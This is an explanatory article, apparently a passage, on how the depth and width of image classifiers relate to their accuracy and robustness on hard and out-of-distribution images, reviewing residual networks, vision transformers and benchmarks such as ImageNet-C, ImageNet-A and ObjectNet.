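# How network depth and width affect robustness to hard and out-of-distribution images

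## Depth, width and images unlike the training data

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "tabby cat" or "bookshop". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which pass the image through a series of arithmetic steps called layers. A training procedure adjusts the numbers used in these layers, called weights or parameters, until the network gives the right labels for a large collection of example images. An engineer can make a network bigger by increasing its depth, which is the number of successive layers, or its width, which is the number of channels or units in each layer.

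Making a network deeper or wider usually raises its accuracy on new images from the same source as the training images. It is much less clear which change helps more with images that are hard to recognise or come from a different source, and whether the remaining errors resemble human errors. Researchers have studied these questions in several ways, but their results are hard to compare, partly because a "bigger" network can mean several things.

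### From pixels to a label

A photograph enters the network as a grid of pixels, typically 224 × 224, with one number each for red, green and blue at every pixel. Each colour's numbers form a sheet, called a channel. In a convolutional network, a layer slides a small window, often 3 × 3 pixels, across the grid. At each position it multiplies the numbers under the window by a set of weights, called a filter, and adds up the products. Each filter produces one new sheet, in effect a map of where some pattern occurs in the image. A layer with 64 filters produces 64 sheets, which are the input channels of the next layer. Between layers, the network applies a nonlinear rule, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. Without it, the layers together would be equivalent to a single linear step.

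As an image passes through the network, the grid shrinks and the number of channels grows. In ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, the image ends up as a 7 × 7 grid with 2,048 channels. The network averages each channel into one number, and a final linear layer turns the 2,048 averages into a score for each label.

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced vision transformers (ViTs) as an alternative to convolution. A ViT cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of blocks in which every patch can use information from all the others. Width is the length of each list, and depth is the number of blocks.

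### Residual connections

Adding layers used to stop improving accuracy at quite shallow depths. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) trained two plain convolutional networks on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. The 18-layer network mislabelled 27.94% of the validation images and the 34-layer network 28.54%. Overfitting could not explain the gap, because the deeper network also did worse on the training images. This is odd because a 34-layer network could in principle match the 18-layer one by copying its layers and having the other 16 pass their input along unchanged, but training did not find that solution.

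The remedy was to make "do nothing" easy to reach. A residual connection, or shortcut, carries a block's input *x* around the block and adds it to the output:

*y* = *F*(*x*) + *x*

The layers inside the block now supply only a correction *F*(*x*), and training can switch off a useless block by driving its weights toward zero. Adding shortcuts, with no extra parameters, cut the 34-layer network's error to 25.03%, compared with 27.88% for the 18-layer network with shortcuts. A 152-layer version reached 21.43%. A common explanation is that shortcuts keep the training signal from fading as it passes back through many layers. Kaiming He and colleagues thought fading was unlikely to explain why deeper plain networks had done worse, since those networks already had normalisation steps that prevented it. They left the cause open.

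Shortcuts increased the depth at which networks stop improving, but did not remove the limit. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32-pixel thumbnails in ten classes, a 1,202-layer residual network had a higher test error than a 110-layer one (7.93% against 6.43%). A decade later, *Step by Step Network* (Han, Ye and colleagues, 2025) still described residual models as levelling off at around one hundred layers. It attributed this partly to the way each block adds its output to a running total, so that the original input makes up a shrinking share of what later blocks receive. That share, measured as a ratio of standard deviations, averaged about 0.5 in a 122-layer transformer but fell almost to zero early in training in a 482-layer one.

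### Reading the names

The 50 in "ResNet-50" is the number of layers with weights. ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 share the same widths and differ only in depth, as do ResNet-18 and ResNet-34. ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 differ in more than depth, because He and colleagues built ResNet-50 from a different block, with three layers instead of two and four times as many channels at its output.

WRN-28-10 is a wide residual network with 28 convolutional layers and ten times as many channels as a thin baseline. ViT names give the model's size (Base, Large, Huge) followed by the patch size, so ViT-L/16 is the Large model with 16 × 16 pixel patches.

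| Name | Depth | Width | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 50 layers | 64 to 512 channels in the 3 × 3 layers | 25.6 million |
| ResNet-152 | 152 layers | as ResNet-50 | 60.2 million |
| WRN-28-10 | 28 layers | 160 to 640 channels | 36.5 million |
| ViT-B/16 | 12 blocks | 768 | 86 million |
| ViT-L/16 | 24 blocks | 1,024 | 307 million |

ViT-L has twice as many blocks as ViT-B, and each block is a third wider. A study that compares only these two models therefore cannot separate the effects of depth and width. Comparing ViT-L's 24 blocks with the layers of a 50-layer network does not help either, because each transformer block contains several layers.

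### What doubling costs

A 3 × 3 convolution with 64 input and 64 output channels has 3 × 3 × 64 × 64 = 36,864 weights, because each of its 64 filters needs nine weights per input channel. Two such layers have 73,728 weights, and one layer with 128 input and 128 output channels has 147,456. Doubling the depth therefore doubles the number of weights, while doubling the width quadruples it, because a wider layer has more filters and each filter has more inputs. In general, *d* layers of width *w* have 9*dw*² weights, so one layer of 128 channels has as many weights as four layers of 64.

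*EfficientNet* (Tan and Le, 2019) points out that the number of multiplications follows the same rule as long as the grid stays the same size. A layer applies every weight at every position, so the 64-channel layer needs about 116 million multiplications on a 56 × 56 grid and a quarter of that on a 28 × 28 grid. From each stage to the next, ResNet-34 halves the side of the grid and doubles the channels, which keeps the computation per layer level while the weights per layer quadruple. An extra layer in the last stage needs as much computation as one in the first, and 64 times as many weights.

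### Equal parameters, equal compute, equal accuracy

We can't say whether depth is better than width until we decide what the two networks should have in common. There are three usual choices, and studies often switch between them.

Many researchers compare networks with the same number of parameters. This is a natural choice when storage is scarce, and parameter count roughly indicates how much a network can memorise, but networks with similar parameter counts can require very different amounts of computation. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) lists a ViT-Base with 8 × 8 patches at 86.5 million parameters and 78.5 billion operations per image. With 64 × 64 patches, the same model has 95.3 million parameters and needs 0.93 billion operations.

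Networks matched on compute can differ just as much in parameters. In *Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition*, Byra, Olszowiec and colleagues (2026) passed images through a single transformer block twelve times. This kept the depth at twelve successive steps and left the computation unchanged, but cut the parameters from 86.6 million to 8.6 million. ImageNet accuracy fell only from 78.9% to 77.9%. At half the width, the same change lowered accuracy by ten points. *Training Crossroads for Recurrent Vision Transformers* (2026) concludes that the ordinary ViT is preferable when compute is limited, and the recurrent one when memory is limited.

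Whether depth or width makes better use of compute depends partly on how compute is measured. When Dehghani and colleagues scaled a small ViT, adding width improved accuracy more efficiently at small sizes and adding depth did so at larger ones, whether they counted parameters or operations. But when they measured milliseconds per image, a 48-layer model no longer clearly beat a wide one, because layers have to run one after another while the channels within a layer can run in parallel. Widening also adds less to memory use. According to *Fast and Accurate Model Scaling* (2021), quadrupling a network's operations by deepening it quadruples the number of intermediate values it produces, while doing so by widening it only doubles that number.

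When comparing networks on difficult images, it is most important to match their ordinary accuracy, meaning accuracy on fresh images from the training source. Better classifiers tend to do better on every kind of picture, so if a deep network beats a shallow one on strange photographs, depth may have contributed nothing beyond making the network better in general. In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) trained 100 copies of a 62-layer ResNet and 100 copies of a 14-layer ResNet of double width on CIFAR-10. The two groups had statistically indistinguishable accuracy, yet they tended to get different images wrong. The networks were not matched on size, since by the arithmetic above the deep one has roughly 0.95 million parameters and the wide one 0.7 million.

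Comparing networks requires training many copies of each, because training starts from random weights and results vary. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026) reports average accuracies of 91.19% for ResNet-20 and 92.05% for ResNet-56 over repeated CIFAR-10 runs. The best and worst ResNet-56 runs differed by 3.19 points, so comparing one run of each network could easily have ranked them in the wrong order.

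### Wide Residual Networks and the size of the training set

The debate over ordinary accuracy goes back to *Wide Residual Networks*, in which Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016) objected to the push for ever deeper networks that ResNet had started. Their 40-layer network, with four times the usual width and 8.9 million parameters, had a 4.53% error rate on CIFAR-10. A thin 1,001-layer network with 10.2 million parameters had a 4.92% error rate and took eight times as long to train. The thin network reached 4.64% with a smaller training batch, however, so the margin is slim. Their larger WRN-28-10 reached 4.00%, but it had 3.6 times as many parameters as the thin network, so the comparison is not like for like. They concluded that the strength of residual networks comes from the residual blocks rather than from extreme depth.

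Zagoruyko and Komodakis's own ImageNet results are less one-sided. An 18-layer network at twice the standard width (45.6 million parameters) had an error rate of 25.58%, and a 34-layer network at 1.5 times the standard width (48.6 million) had one of 24.5%. They call such pairs similar, though the deeper network's error rate was about one percentage point lower.

Later work mostly recommends increasing both depth and width. Tan and Le found that accuracy soon saturates when width alone increases, and that the same widening helps more in a deeper network with higher-resolution images. In *Getting ViT in Shape*, Alabdulmohsin, Zhai and colleagues (2023) estimated that the best depth for a vision transformer grows with compute to the power 0.45 and the best width to the power 0.22. *Falcon Perception* (2026) compared five shapes of about 300 million parameters each, in a sweep it labels as fixed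 compute. The top two, 42 layers of width 512 and 20 layers of width 768, scored within a point of each other. The benefit of adding depth or width seems to depend on the starting network, since there is a lot to gain from widening a thousand thin layers or from adding layers to a wide network that has only eight.

Whether a larger network does better also depends on the size of its training set. A network is overparameterised when it has enough parameters, and usually more than enough, to fit its whole training set. The 1,202-layer ResNet, with 19.4 million parameters for 50,000 thumbnails, got its training error below 0.1% but did worse on test images than a network a tenth its size. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues pre-trained on ImageNet alone, ViT-L/16 scored 76.53% on ImageNet and the smaller ViT-B/16 scored 77.91%. With 303 million pre-training images, the larger model did better, scoring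 87.12% against 84.15% for the smaller one.

### Three kinds of difficult image

An image is hard if people or models often fail to recognise it, even if it comes from the same collection as the training images. A photograph of a heron mostly hidden in reeds could be an example. People and models may fail on different images, so we need to specify who finds an image hard and how we measure that. Difficulty for people might be measured by how long they must look at the image, and difficulty for networks by the share of trained copies that classify it correctly, which Nguyen and colleagues computed for every CIFAR-10 test image.

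An image is out-of-distribution (OOD) for a classifier if it comes from a different source than the training images or if someone has altered it. For example, a photograph of a kitchen chair lying on its side on a bed is OOD for a classifier trained on photographs of chairs upright on floors, although most people would recognize the chair at once. ObjectNet is a test set of such photographs, with household objects at unusual angles and in unusual places. Dosovitskiy and colleagues' largest model scored 88.55% on ImageNet and 61.7% on ObjectNet. The two sets do not cover the same classes, so the odd angles may not account for the whole drop. Natural robustness is accuracy under changes like these, which arise from circumstances such as pose, blur or a new camera.

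An attacker makes an adversarial image by slightly altering an image that the network labels correctly, such as a clear photograph of a panda. The attacker shifts each pixel by at most a few brightness levels, in a pattern computed to raise the score of a wrong label. The picture looks unchanged to a person, but the network now labels it "gibbon". Random noise of the same strength would usually do little harm, which is one reason to distinguish adversarial robustness from natural robustness, since a network can have a lot of one and very little of the other.

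### Two intuitions about depth

If two networks have the same budget, does the deeper or the wider one handle images unlike the training data better, and are its mistakes also more like people's? Two plausible arguments lead to opposite answers.

One argument for depth is that more layers build more abstract features. Early layers respond to edges and textures, and later ones to parts and whole objects. An abstract notion of "chair" should still apply when a change of angle would prevent a match on texture. Tan and Le give the usual version of this argument, which is that deeper networks capture richer features and generalise well to new tasks, while wider ones capture finer detail and are easier to train.

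*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) provides some evidence for the build-up. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the output of one layer, with the network itself left unchanged, to test what information that layer makes available. In ResNet-50, the probes' error on ImageNet fell almost continuously, from 94% after the first block to 31% after the last. The later layers put information into a form that a simple classifier can use. They add no information about the image, since each layer computes only from the output of the previous one. But the probes were trained and tested on ImageNet, so the decline in error doesn't show whether later layers would also help with the chair on the bed.

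The opposing intuition is that more layers give errors more chances to grow. A little blur slightly shifts the numbers entering the first layer. If every layer stretched that shift by 10%, ten layers would multiply it by 2.6 and fifty layers by 117. If every layer shrank it by 10%, fifty layers would leave about half a percent of it. Whether the shift grows or shrinks depends on the trained weights, not on depth alone. Weights that shrank every difference would cause another problem, because a network has to stretch some small differences to tell a wolf from a husky.

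## How robustness on hard images is measured

Researchers have built several test sets to measure robustness on hard images, such as photographs of a chair on a bed. Nearly all of these sets use ImageNet's classes, so a classifier trained on ImageNet can be tested on them without further training. The sets differ a great deal in what makes their images difficult. A network can do well on blurred photographs and badly on objects in odd poses, so calling it "more robust" means little without specifying the test set.

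### ImageNetV2: a fresh sample

The mildest test uses new images but does not deliberately make them different from the original test images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated the procedure used to produce the ImageNet validation images. They drew candidates from the same source, Flickr, and from about the same years. Then they paid online workers to pick out, from grids of 48 pictures, those that showed a given class. At least ten workers judged each image, and the share who picked it is its selection frequency. For each class, the researchers chose ten images whose selection frequencies matched those of the original validation images, for a total of 10,000.

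Networks typically scored 11 to 14 points lower on the new images, and Recht and colleagues concluded that these images were a little harder. With 10,000 images, sampling error is only about one point, too small to explain the drop. Years of tuning against the old images don't seem to explain it either, because the ranking of the networks hardly changed and more accurate networks tended to lose slightly less. When the researchers instead took the ten most frequently selected images in each class, the networks scored about two points higher than on the original set. Both new versions contained correctly labelled photographs from the same pool, but average accuracy differed by 14 points. That is about as large as the gap between the best and worst convolutional networks they tested, excluding AlexNet (the eight-layer network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest) and a few small networks of similar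 accuracy.

Some of the drop may come from the matching itself. Selection frequency is noisy with only about ten workers per image, so matching on it can let in images that are harder than they appear. Engstrom and colleagues later put the true drop at less than 3.6 points, according to *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019). People don't seem to find the new images harder. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment in which people labelled the old and new sets about equally well.

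### ImageNet-C and its two error scores

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 computer-generated corruptions to the ImageNet validation images, including camera noise, motion blur, snow, fog, pixelation and JPEG compression. Each corruption has five levels of severity, so every image has 75 corrupted versions. The object's pose and background do not change, so ImageNet-C measures robustness to degraded images but not to unusual angles.

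Some corruptions are much harsher than others. To put them on a common scale, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a network's errors by AlexNet's. If *E*(*f*, *s*, *c*) is the error rate of network *f* under corruption *c* at severity *s*, its corruption error is

CE(*f*, *c*) = Σₛ *E*(*f*, *s*, *c*) / Σₛ *E*(AlexNet, *s*, *c*)

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of this ratio over the 15 corruptions, written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better. ResNet-18 scores 84.7 and ResNet-50 scores 76.7.

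ResNet-50 also makes fewer mistakes on undamaged photographs (23.9%, against 43.5% for AlexNet), so its lower mCE doesn't show that it copes better with damage. The relative corruption error subtracts each network's clean error first:

Relative CE(*f*, *c*) = Σₛ [*E*(*f*, *s*, *c*) − *E*(*f*, clean)] / Σₛ [*E*(AlexNet, *s*, *c*) − *E*(AlexNet, clean)]

Suppose that fog, averaged over the five severities, raises AlexNet's error to 80% and ResNet-50's to 60%. The corruption error is then 60/80, or 75%, which looks like a large improvement. But fog raised ResNet-50's error by 36.1 points and AlexNet's by 36.5, so the relative corruption error is 36.1/36.5, or 99%. Hendrycks and Dietterich similarly found that from AlexNet to ResNet, mCE improved along with clean accuracy, while relative mCE got somewhat worse.

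The relative score is also biased. A blur heavy enough to reduce both networks to random guessing would push both error rates to nearly 100%, a rise of about 76 points for ResNet-50 and 56 for AlexNet, so the more accurate network would appear more fragile. Neither score is fully trustworthy unless the two networks have the same error rate on clean images, in which case both scores always rank them the same way on any one corruption.

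### ImageNet-A and the network that filtered it

Hendrycks and colleagues wanted real, unaltered photographs that networks get wrong. For 200 ImageNet classes, they downloaded images from iNaturalist, Flickr and DuckDuckGo and ran them through two ResNet-50s. They tried ten crops of each image and discarded the image if any crop gave the right label, or if either network assigned that label more than 15% confidence. Next they limited each type of confusion, such as Persian cat with lynx, to 15 images. Finally they selected clear, unambiguous photographs by hand. Of 81,413 dragonfly pictures, 8,925 remained after the network filtering, 1,452 after the limit on repeated confusions, and 80 after the selection by hand.

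ImageNet-A has 7,500 images. The graduate students who built it estimated that they could label about 90% of them correctly. Ordinary classifiers usually reach 90% or more on normal photographs of the same classes, but a newly trained ResNet-50 scored only 2.17% on ImageNet-A.

A test set made up of images that ResNet-50 mislabels is a poor way to compare ResNet-50 with other networks. Suppose two equally good networks, A and B, each mislabel 2,000 of 10,000 photographs, and 1,200 of those mistakes are shared. If we keep only the photographs that A mislabels, A scores 0% and B scores 40%. If we had filtered with B, the scores would be reversed. B scores higher on A's mistakes because it makes different mistakes, not because it is the better network.

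This matters for depth, because ResNets of different depths are an obvious comparison to make:

| Network | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 1.15% |
| ResNet-34 | 1.87% |
| ResNet-50 | 2.17% |
| ResNet-101 | 4.72% |
| ResNet-152 | 6.05% |

Depth seems to start improving accuracy on ImageNet-A after 50 layers. Hendrycks and colleagues took results like these as evidence that making a network deeper and wider is enough to improve accuracy on such images. But Taori and colleagues found the same pattern across many kinds of network. Networks less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet scored close to chance (0.5%) on ImageNet-A. Above that level, each extra percentage point on ImageNet came with at least eight extra points on ImageNet-A. The rise starts at exactly the accuracy of ResNet-50, the network used to filter the images, so it is most likely a product of the filter. Filtering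 with a ResNet-101 would presumably have moved the start of the rise to 101 layers.

The images are also hard for networks other than ResNet-50. DenseNet-121, which has a different pattern of connections and wasn't used in the filtering, scored only 2.16%. But the size of the gap between ResNet-50 and a better network is not a reliable measure of progress. Taori and colleagues point to a similar case in language research. When a filtered test called Swag came out, the best model scored 59%, and two months later a new model called BERT scored 86%.

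### ObjectNet: pose, background and viewpoint

A classifier can recognise many chairs in web photographs partly from the floor they stand on. *ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) removes such cues by randomising each object's background, rotation and camera viewpoint. Participants took the photographs in their own homes. Object recognisers did 40–45% worse on *ObjectNet* than on other benchmarks.

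The collection has no training images, which makes it harder for a network to learn patterns specific to its photographs. The researchers also wanted to know what their images tested. According to TechTalks' *Why computer vision algorithms need new benchmarks* (2019), they aimed "not to just create images that are difficult for arbitrary reasons".

ObjectNet doesn't have ImageNet-A's bias because no network helped choose its images. But only 113 of its classes overlap with ImageNet's, so a fair comparison uses ImageNet accuracy on the same classes. Borji found possible problems with the labels, but Taori and colleagues note that a substantial drop in accuracy remained after allowing for them. Pose, background and viewpoint also vary together, so we can't tell from a single overall score which of them a deeper network handles better.

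### LAION-C: unfamiliar images for web-trained models

Fog and JPEG artefacts were mostly absent from ImageNet, but large models now train on collections of images from the web, where both are common. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched one such collection, LAION-400M, and easily found pictures resembling the corruptions in ImageNet-C. A web-trained model may do well on ImageNet-C simply because its training data included similar corruptions.

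They therefore designed six distortions that are unlikely to occur even on the web. One rebuilds the photograph as a mosaic of smaller pictures, and another redraws it in bent vertical lines. The others add digital glitches, cover the image with geometric shapes or stickers, or lay a checkerboard of light and dark over it. Each has five levels of strength. The test contains about 131,000 distorted images, which models must sort into 16 broad categories, such as bird, boat and chair. LAION-C is about 70 from LAION on a standard measure of distance between image collections, while ImageNet-C is about 40 from LAION.

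Scores also varied more on LAION-C. Across nine models pre-trained on LAION images, the standard deviation was about 27 points, compared with about 10 on other OOD test sets. This wider spread makes differences between architectures easier to see. Li and colleagues also tested 19 people in a laboratory, and the best models matched or beat the best participants, whereas many earlier comparisons had favoured people.

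The researchers set the strongest level of each distortion so that either people or a ViT-B performed at chance. This could put ViT-B at some disadvantage against the deeper and wider ViT-L, a milder version of the ImageNet-A problem. The distortions are also unlike anything a camera produces, so a high score shows tolerance of them but may not predict accuracy on photos of a foggy road.

### Effective robustness

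To separate robustness from general quality, Taori and colleagues compared each network with others of the same ordinary accuracy. They evaluated 204 ImageNet models. Using the 78 that had only standard ImageNet training, they plotted accuracy on each OOD set against accuracy on ordinary images and fitted a line through the points. (They first rescaled the accuracies with a logit transformation, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%.) The effective robustness of a network *f* is its height above that line:

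ρ(*f*) = acc₂(*f*) − β(acc₁(*f*))

Here acc₁ is accuracy on the ordinary test set, acc₂ is accuracy on the OOD set, and β gives the accuracy the line predicts. A network on the line scores zero, however accurate it is.

Recht and colleagues also collected 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and found that a network's accuracy on them was roughly 1.69 times its accuracy on the original test set, minus 72.7 points. For ImageNetV2, it was 1.11 times the original accuracy, minus 20.2 points. These are straight lines without the logit step, but they serve the same purpose. As a worked example, the table applies them to two pairs of deep and wide networks.

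| Network | Test | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Predicted by the line | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | CIFAR-10 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 85.3% | −0.1 |
| WRN-28-10 | CIFAR-10 | 95.9% | 89.7% | 89.4% | +0.3 |
| DenseNet-161 | ImageNet | 77.1% | 65.3% | 65.4% | −0.1 |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 78.3% | 67.0% | 66.7% | +0.3 |

WRN-28-10 has about a quarter of the depth of ResNet-110 and about twenty times as many parameters. It scores 4.5 points higher on the new images, and its accuracy drops by 6.2 points on them, compared with 8.3 for ResNet-110. Its higher ordinary accuracy predicts 4.1 of the 4.5 points, and the remaining 0.4 is well within the sampling error for 2,000 images. The larger network therefore has higher OOD accuracy but no detectable gain in effective robustness. The same is true of ResNet-152, which has about twice as many parameters as DenseNet-161.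 It scores 1.7 points higher on ImageNetV2, and its higher ordinary accuracy predicts 1.3 of those points.

This is the usual result. The line explained practically all the variation among standard models on ImageNetV2 (*r*² = 1.00) and 95% on ObjectNet. Those models ranged from AlexNet to networks with well over a hundred layers, and changing the architecture mostly moved them along the line rather than above it.

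The main exceptions were models trained on much more data, but the extra data didn't always help. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, while a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images had −0.23. Effective robustness to computed corruptions correlated only weakly with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (0.24), and effective robustness to adversarial images had almost no correlation with it (−0.05).

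A deep network can score zero even if its depth made it more robust. The line runs through existing networks, many of which became more accurate by becoming bigger. If extra depth always improved robustness and ordinary accuracy together, the line would already include that benefit, and every deep network would score zero. A zero therefore means that depth helped on OOD images no more than other common ways of gaining accuracy do. The score also assumes that the networks share their training data. ImageNet accuracy isn't in-distribution accuracy for a model trained on web images, so such a model can land above the line because of its training data.

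### Minimum viewing time

The test sets above give little information about which images people find hard. In *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023) measured an image's difficulty by how long people need to see it before they can recognise the object in it. They used 2,500 photographs from ImageNet and 2,500 from ObjectNet, covering 50 kinds of household object.

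Each trial began with a cross in the center of the screen for half a second. The photograph then appeared for 17, 50, 100, 150 or 250 milliseconds, or for 10 seconds. A scrambled pattern called a mask followed immediately to stop the viewer from processing the image further. The viewer then chose one of 50 object names, with no time limit, and had to guess if unsure. Viewers had time to move their eyes to a second part of the picture only at 10 seconds. Seven people saw each image at each duration, and nobody saw the same image twice. After removing faulty images and trials, the researchers had 200,382 judgments of 4,771 images from 2,647 online workers.

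An image's minimum viewing time (MVT) is the shortest duration at which most viewers name the object correctly. With seven viewers per duration, this is a rough measure for any single image. If 60% of all people could recognise a picture at 100 milliseconds, a random group of seven would still lack a correct majority 29% of the time. Averages over hundreds of images are much more reliable.

Mayo and colleagues measured how difficulty was distributed by counting the wrong answers among each image's 42 judgments. Most images had few, and nearly 90% of benchmark performance came from images that were easy for people. An overall score is therefore a poor measure of accuracy on the hard ones. If 90% of a test set is easy, raising accuracy on the hard images from 50% to 60% adds one percentage point to the overall score, as does raising accuracy on the easy images from 95% to about 96%.

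ImageNet and ObjectNet had almost the same distribution of difficulty, even though networks do far worse on ObjectNet. An odd angle or background apparently doesn't make an object much harder for people to recognise, so whether an image is OOD for a network is largely separate from whether it is hard for a person. But the way the researchers prepared the images may have narrowed the difference between the datasets. They cropped every photograph around the object so that viewers wouldn't have to search for it, which removed most of the clutter. They also chose ObjectNet images in which the cropped object was centred and clear. MVT measures how hard an object is to recognise once someone has found it, so the heron in the reeds could be rated easier than it would be in the full photograph.

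Not all home computers display a 17-millisecond flash accurately, so 12 people also viewed 200 of the images on a fast monitor in a laboratory, at four durations. At intermediate durations, their accuracy was close to that of the online workers. At 17 milliseconds, they were right about half as often as the online workers, probably because slow home screens had shown the picture for roughly twice as long. The shortest online durations are therefore best treated as a ranking rather than as exact times. At 10 seconds, the laboratory group was almost always right, which shows that the hard images were recognisable. The online workers scored about ten points lower at that duration and may have been distracted.

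Images with long viewing times also tended to be difficult for a ResNet-50. It learned them later in training, reached its final prediction at a later layer, and changed that prediction after smaller adversarial alterations. But the researchers could correctly sort only 47.7% of images into short, medium and long viewing times using all three measures, so difficulty for people and difficulty for this network can't be substituted for each other.

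### Images that almost every network gets right or wrong

Ordinary ImageNet accuracy also hides differences between networks because it includes many images that nearly all networks get right or nearly all get wrong. *Trivial or Impossible* (Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues, 2021) compared 11 models chosen to be very different, including ResNet-152, a vision transformer, a heavily compressed network, and CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images paired with text. For 46.0% of the ImageNet validation images, at least ten models gave the right label, and for another 11.5%, at least ten gave a wrong one. Nearly all the differences between the models came from the remaining 42.5%.

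In a more controlled experiment, Meding and colleagues trained 13 variants of a ResNet-18, with changes such as a different architecture, optimiser or order of training images. The networks averaged about 69% accuracy, and all 13 were right on 48.2% of the images. If their errors had been independent, all 13 would have been right on fewer than 1%. Wrong labels in ImageNet explained only a small part of this agreement.

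If a deeper network beats a wider one by one point on the whole validation set, and the whole difference comes from the 42.5% of images on which models disagree, the gap on those images is about 2.4 points. When Meding and colleagues removed the images at both extremes of difficulty, models whose errors had seemed similar looked far more different. Part of this change is arithmetic, since removing images on which models agree necessarily reduces agreement. They reply that any two models could still have agreed on the remaining images.

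When shown one image from each extreme of difficulty, observers picked the one that was easier for networks 81.4% of the time. The models' mean accuracy was 61% on photographs that observers rated as normally presented and 34% on those they rated as very odd. Images showing several kinds of object were also harder for the models.

### Which scores could reveal an effect of depth or width

If a deep and a wide network have the same training data and ordinary accuracy, comparing their robustness requires a test on which their scores can still differ. ImageNetV2 is poorly suited to this because ordinary accuracy predicts accuracy on it so well that two matched networks will nearly always score about the same, even if one is much better with unusual poses. ObjectNet is more promising because ordinary accuracy predicts its scores less closely and no network was used to choose its photographs.

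ImageNet-C is useful mainly because it gives a separate error for each of its 15 corruptions. If depth helped with blur and width helped with noise, these errors could show it even if the average did not. ImageNet-A is unsuitable for any comparison that includes ResNet-50, and may be unsuitable for close relatives such as ResNet-101. LAION-C is the better choice for web-trained models, though its ViT-B results call for some caution.

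By grouping images by MVT, researchers can test whether extra layers help most with the images that take people longest to recognise, which OOD accuracy can't show. Two networks might be equally accurate on images that people recognise in 50 milliseconds but differ on those that need 10 seconds. Because the hard groups are small, researchers would need to train several copies of each network to tell such a difference from chance.

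A test is most sensitive to differences between networks when it uses images on which models disagree, but a separate group of networks, not the ones being compared, should select those images. If a ResNet-50 and a wide ResNet were being compared on images they had helped select, their own errors would shape the test, as ResNet-50's errors shaped ImageNet-A.

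## Comparisons of networks already trained

The easiest way to study depth and width is to download networks that other people have trained, run them on a hard test set, and see how scores change from the smallest member of a family to the largest. One study can cover hundreds of networks this way. But the people who released the networks chose the training data, training recipe and sizes, and often changed several of these at once.

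### Corrupted photographs

VGG-11 and VGG-19 are older convolutional networks without residual connections, with the same channel widths but different depths. In Hendrycks and Dietterich's ImageNet-C results, VGG-19's eight extra layers lowered the mean corruption error (mCE) from 93.5 to 88.9. The error on clean images also fell, from 31.0% to 27.6%, and the relative mCE, which subtracts the clean error first, barely changed, from 123.3 to 122.9. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales each channel's values without changing the network's depth or width, lowered VGG-19's mCE to 81.6, a bigger improvement than the eight extra layers gave.

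The only plain ResNets in the study were ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, which use different blocks and so differ in more than depth. ResNet-50 had the lower mCE but a slightly higher relative mCE (105.0 against 103.9). The difference in relative error varied widely between corruptions. ResNet-50's was lower for fog (79 against 89) but higher for frosted-glass blur (126 against 116) and pixelation (111 against 97). The relative score's bias against accurate networks may explain the higher values, but not the lower one for fog.

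Two other families improved on both scores:

| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| DenseNet-161 | 22.9% | 66.4 | 84.6 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2 | 80.1 |

DenseNet-161 is both deeper and wider than DenseNet-121. ResNeXt, a ResNet whose 3 × 3 layers work in parallel groups of channels, comes in more than one width at 101 layers, so ResNeXts of different depths may also differ in width. Hendrycks and Dietterich suggest that more depth and more width may both improve robustness further, but these comparisons can't separate their effects.

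DenseNet-161 and ResNeXt-50 have the same clean error, so ordinary accuracy can't explain the difference in their robustness. The DenseNet has more than three times as many layers, and its mCE is 1.8 points lower. But it also has a different pattern of connections, which can matter a great deal. ResNet-50 and ResNeXt-50, for example, have the same number of layers, but their mCEs differ by 8.5 points.

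Hendrycks and Dietterich also tested how stable a network's predictions are. Their ImageNet-P turns each photograph into a sequence of more than 30 frames, in which the picture might slide, tilt or brighten a little. The score is how often the predicted label changes along the sequence, with AlexNet set to 100. It fell from 74.9 for VGG-11 to 66.9 for VGG-19, and the larger ResNet, DenseNet and ResNeXt models were also more stable than the smaller ones. The VGG result is evidence against the idea that extra layers simply amplify small changes in the input.

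### Photographs that fooled ResNet-50

Hendrycks and colleagues report ImageNet-A scores for several families in which only one dimension changes:

| Family | What grows | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, -101, -152 | depth | 2.17%, 4.72%, 6.05% |
| The same with squeeze-and-excitation | depth | 6.17%, 8.55%, 9.35% |
| Res2Net-50, -101, -152 | depth | 14.59%, 21.84%, 22.4% |
| ResNeXt-50, -101 (32×4d) | depth | 4.81%, 5.85% |
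| ResNeXt-101 (32×4d), (32×8d) | width | 5.85%, 10.2% |
| DeiT-tiny, -small, -base | width | 7.25%, 19.1%, 28.2% |

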